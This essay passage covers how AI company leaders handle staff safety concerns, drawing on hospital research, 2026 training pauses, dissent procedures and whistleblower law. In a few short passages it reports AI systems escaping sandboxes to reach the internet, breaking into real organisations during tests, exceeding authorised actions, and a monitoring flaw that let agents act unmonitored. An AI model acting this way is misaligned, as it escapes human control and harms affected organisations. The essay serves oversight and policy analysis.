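Even the hopeful result is uncertain, because the researchers randomised units, not individual nurses. The executives came only during the day, and nurses who were busy or uninterested could stay away, so those who attended may already have thought better of management. The hospital had also dealt with 8 of the 12 problems that staff raised, such as badly maintained beds, before the second survey, so the trial can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of fixing problems.

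### When managers asked and ratings fell

Tucker and Singer ran a much larger trial, reported in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2013). They drew 92 American hospitals at random, then randomly picked 24 for an 18-month programme that began in January 2005. Senior managers, including chief executives, watched staff at work, held meetings about safety and decided with local managers which problems to tackle. Twenty hospitals completed the programme (the paper's abstract gives 19). Nurses rated whether quality and safety were improving on a five-point scale before and after the programme.

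The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 work areas that took part, and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas of the control hospitals. Tucker and Singer had expected the programme to raise ratings, but after adjusting for differences such as hospital size, they estimated that it had lowered them slightly, by 0.17 points.

On average, the managers and staff identified 19 problems in each area and acted on 11. Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits raised hopes the hospitals didn't meet, and that asking for ideas and then disregarding them has "a hidden, psychological cost". In one emergency department, the manager spent a whole safety meeting having staff rank their problems. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. On a ward in another hospital, executives saw that the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once and agreed with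 staff to move it. That ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning the hospital could fix them within 30 days. They also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems solved. Solving the most serious problems had no clear effect. The paper reports a gain of a full point from a typical increase in the share of easy fixes, but its coefficient seems to describe a move from no easy fixes to all easy fixes. If so, the typical gain was nearer 0.3 points from easy fixes and about 0.2 from senior managers' involvement.

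These findings are weaker than the overall result because the hospitals chose which problems to solve. The finding about easy problems comes from 24 work areas in eight hospitals. The share of problems that an area solved had no detectable link with its rating, which casts more doubt on the idea that action is what counts. People who have just listed 19 hazards may also rate their hospital lower simply because they notice hazards more. The safety officer at one hospital thought that the visits made staff more aware of problems and that the lack of solutions then caused resentment.

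Success stories about such programmes can also mislead. Tucker and Singer mention an earlier group of seven hospitals, only two of which kept up the visits for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but nobody reported what happened at the five that stopped.

The trial suggests that leaders of an AI company should not ask for more concerns than they can handle. If the chief executive starts a monthly session with the testers but does not act on what they raise, each unanswered concern can make them doubt that he will heed them, much as an override does. He would do better to have spare engineers and computing power ready at the first session than to use it only to collect concerns. Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* similarly advises acting on known problems before collecting large numbers of new reports.

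The advice about easy problems applies less well to AI companies. Tucker and Singer think it worked because problems on a ward tend to be of similar importance, so fixing many small ones does the most good. At an AI company, one weak safeguard could matter more than all the other problems together. If a chief executive promptly replaces the testers' broken software but then launches over their objection, he will have a good record of solving problems, but the testers will learn to bring him only those that are easy to fix.

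### Costly precautions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 AI leaders took several precautions that delayed their own companies' work. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra. It held back its larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, until 28 August. When OpenAI began moving Astra work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, so safety researchers were among the first who could resume.

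OpenAI said it "incurred great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told the magazine that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by several weeks, which may well have cost more than the computing power.

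OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training.

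On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it reported that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's pause, though Anthropic later also delayed training its next model.

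### Whether staff had asked for the pauses

Staff could take these decisions as proof that warnings count. Training stopped and launches slipped, which everyone in the company could see. For a tester who has heard many statements about priorities, the halt in training is better evidence than another statement. Sam Altman told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, according to Forkast, and for a few weeks OpenAI acted accordingly. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, said at the time, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

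But most of these decisions followed incidents that outsiders already knew about or were bound to hear about. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had been refused months before the attack. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. The two employees could reasonably conclude that the attack had persuaded the company and that their emails had achieved nothing.

A pause after a public incident is weak evidence that a leader listens to internal warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of testing thinks her chief executive is equally likely to listen to such warnings or to act only under outside pressure. After a public attack, a leader who listens would pause training 95% of the time, and one who needs outside pressure would do so 85% of the time, because the attack creates that pressure. If he pauses, her estimate that he listens should rise from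 50% to only 53%. Now suppose he instead delays a launch over a test result that no outsider knows about. If a leader who listens would do this 60% of the time and one who needs outside pressure would do it 10% of the time, her estimate should rise from 50% to 86%.

The slower release of Astra falls somewhere between these cases. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced the slowdown because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the August measures. That evidence came from inside the company, so internal test results did change the schedule. But OpenAI's framework already called for a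 halt at the Critical level. OpenAI deserves credit for following its published rule, though accepting advice it was free to reject would have revealed more about its safety culture.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that its leaders listen. The reason came from internal tests, and no public incident with the model is known. But news of the decision came eight days after the September escape, when any release would have attracted close scrutiny. It is also not known whether staff recommended shelving the model or executives decided on their own.

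Leaders may also have paused to keep their staff. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several safety leaders had already gone, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year. If Freedman is right, staff influenced the decision more because they might leave than because of what they recommended. A junior tester who is easy to replace could not count on having the same influence.

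Staff hear about dramatic pauses and scandalous overrides, but probably not about a release delayed four days by a tester's memo. If leaders heed 30 of 40 recommendations and staff know about only the 10 overrides, morale will be lower than the leaders' record warrants. Executives could fix much of this with very little effort by telling staff whose recommendations they accepted. If testers asked OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman could say so at a company meeting and, with their permission, name them. A company could also keep an internal list of safety recommendations and what became of each.

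### Putting a disagreement on record

Leaders will still reject some safety advice, and they should. How much harm this does depends partly on how they do it. An override would be easier for staff to judge and for others to correct if leaders gave written reasons, recorded any dissent, allowed an appeal to the board and set a date for review.

In the Thursday launch example, the chief executive would write a page of reasons before the release. He would state the head of testing's recommendation, his decision and where they disagree. For instance, he might put the chance that the safeguards are inadequate at 5%, while she puts it at 10%. He would also say what evidence would change his mind. The evidence on explained refusals is mixed, so the page's main value may be preventing a quiet override, since he can't explain why he rejected her advice without admitting that he did.

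Next, the head of testing would write her dissent in her own words, and nobody else could edit it. The dispute over Google's Bard might never have arisen if the reviewers' recommendation had gone to senior leaders unchanged, with Jen Gennai's corrections attached. A company should also ask each reviewer for a written position on every major launch, so that writing one doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker. Several of the Challenger engineers who stayed silent on the call before the launch would probably have ticked "no" on a form an hour earlier.

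An *appeal* would let her take the case to a committee of the board before the launch. OpenAI can launch without waiting for its board, but a two-day hold on every disputed launch would be fairly cheap. In the earlier example, a three-week delay cost $60 million, so two days would cost about $5.7 million, and the company wastes that money only if she loses the appeal. By her estimates, the full delay is worth $40 million more than it costs, so the hold pays for itself if the board agrees with her more than about one time in eight. By the chief executive's estimates, the appeal can only lose money, so he shouldn't be the one who decides whether to allow it.

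Appeals could overwhelm the directors or become a routine way to stall. A company could limit this by reserving appeals for major launches or requiring two reviewers to support each one. Directors who meet a few times a year also depend on management for most of what they know, so they need to hear directly from the head of testing.

Finally, setting a *review date* makes everyone find out who was right. The company could launch on Thursday and still run the thousand attempts over the next three weeks. If the failure rate was above 2%, it would have to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the rate was below 2%, the head of testing would learn that her chief executive had judged the risk well, which she would never find out without the review. The review can't undo harm done in the meantime, so it suits mistakes that a company can reverse.

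None of this helps if nobody admits that an override happened, so certain events would need to trigger the procedure automatically.

| Form of quiet override | Event that would start the procedure |
|---|---|
| Compressed testing | Testers make fewer attempts than their plan called for |
| Skipped review | A safety employee disputes the label "minor update" |
| Withheld resources | Testers get less computing power than leaders had agreed |
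| Changed threshold | Someone changes a limit while a result measured against it is waiting for a decision |
| Reversed burden of proof | A launch goes ahead on a result that neither meets nor clearly fails the limit |

Procedures like these exist elsewhere. Since the Columbia accident, NASA has had a formal process for dissent. The two sides set out the facts and their positions in writing, and the next level of management decides. If necessary, the dispute can go up to the agency's head. The NRC lets its own employees file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel examines it, with one member drawn from names the employee suggested, and the employee can appeal the outcome. Both processes deal with disagreements between specialists, and most safety recommendations at an AI company lead to disagreements of this kind.

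There is no good evidence yet on whether such procedures keep AI staff raising concerns, and they could have the opposite effect. Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, as happened to Meta in New Mexico, so company lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns by telephone rather than in writing. A leader could also allow and record every dissent without ever changing a decision. Staff would see this after a year or two from the internal list of recommendations, which would show how many appeals had succeeded.

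### Europe's measure of safety culture

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code dates from July 2025. One of its measures, 8.3, asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people who manage severe risks, and it gives examples of what such a culture looks like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
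- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- those who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that don't favour taking too much risk
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports
- the company tells staff every year about its policy on protecting whistleblowers
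- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks

This list matches the research on voice unusually well. It covers fear and futility, and it treats reports that lead nowhere as a bad sign. A company that took the list seriously would survey its staff about these problems, since no such survey of AI staff is public.

But these are examples, and the code doesn't require a company to run the survey or publish the answers, so it would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken this measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but no fine over safety culture is publicly known. Since the same month, EU whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches, which helps staff in Europe more than those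 in San Francisco.

### California's reporting channels

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company who can deal with the problem. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

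Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update anyone who has made a report on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. The monthly updates should make reporting seem less futile, because employees are less likely to hear nothing and wrongly assume the company has refused to act. Through the quarterly reports, directors can learn of concerns that managers would rather keep from them, though perhaps long after a launch.

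The law's definitions leave large gaps. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices a weak safeguard may have to rely on California's general whistleblower rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain types will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cyberattacks count if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The head of testing worries about a model that helps users break into networks, so her report might not qualify even if the harm reached $2 billion.

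She would be safer if the company's published framework contained the 2% limit, because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks and launching at 5% could then breach it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that fines go up to $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. If the limit exists only in an internal document, or if the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, she may have nothing to report. Most overrides are lawful, and a law against retaliation doesn't require leaders to follow advice.

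From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly summaries of employees' reports. These should give outsiders a first idea of how many people use the law. As with the allegations from Watts Bar, a high number would be hard to interpret.

### Company promises against retaliation

Some companies went further than these laws before they had to. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. It also promised that no agreement would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets any employee raise concerns about breaches or how the company carries out the framework, under a separate policy on raising concerns.

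These promises deal mainly with breaches of the rules. They apply less clearly to an employee who thinks her leaders followed the rules but made a terrible decision. The route to Anthropic's board, for example, is for complaints about an executive's conduct, which is different from the appeal described above.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Their governance section covers decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture, which includes speaking up. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

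The scores predate the 2026 rewriting, and scoring involves some judgement. They also measure written commitments, so a company could get full marks for a non-retaliation policy that its staff don't trust, while one with a modest policy might treat dissenters well. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns evidently did not settle which conversations with outsiders were allowed, given the dispute over its three dismissed researchers.

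### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An outsider who can talk to staff in private might find out whether they believe such promises. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture at regular intervals, and return after a new release or a serious incident. They would also let auditors see how a company divides its computing power. Auditors could then compare how much the testers were promised with how much they got, which would help expose one of the best-hidden forms of override.

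Outside auditing of AI companies is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. They recommend the second, which relies less on what companies say about themselves, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest are not yet feasible. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

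Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders examine its risks. In October 2026, it gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the missing information. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval.

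Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, so a tester who has been overruled can now tell METR. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, which banks can't do with their inspectors. This gives evaluators who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism, and experts told Reuters that it makes the evaluators' independence a concern.

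OpenAI has promised to embed evaluators too. So far it has run a pilot in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. They found, among other things, a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent evaluation.

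Nearly all of this work concerns models and technical systems. The reviews that METR had listed by 5 November cover sections of Anthropic's August risk report and OpenAI's monitoring, and none has staff or safety culture in its title. However, METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff. Evaluators could choose the employees at random, as the NRC did at Watts Bar. Random selection matters because colleagues would notice who kept visiting six evaluators in a shared office. Staff would also need the clear rules on talking to outsiders that the three dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for.
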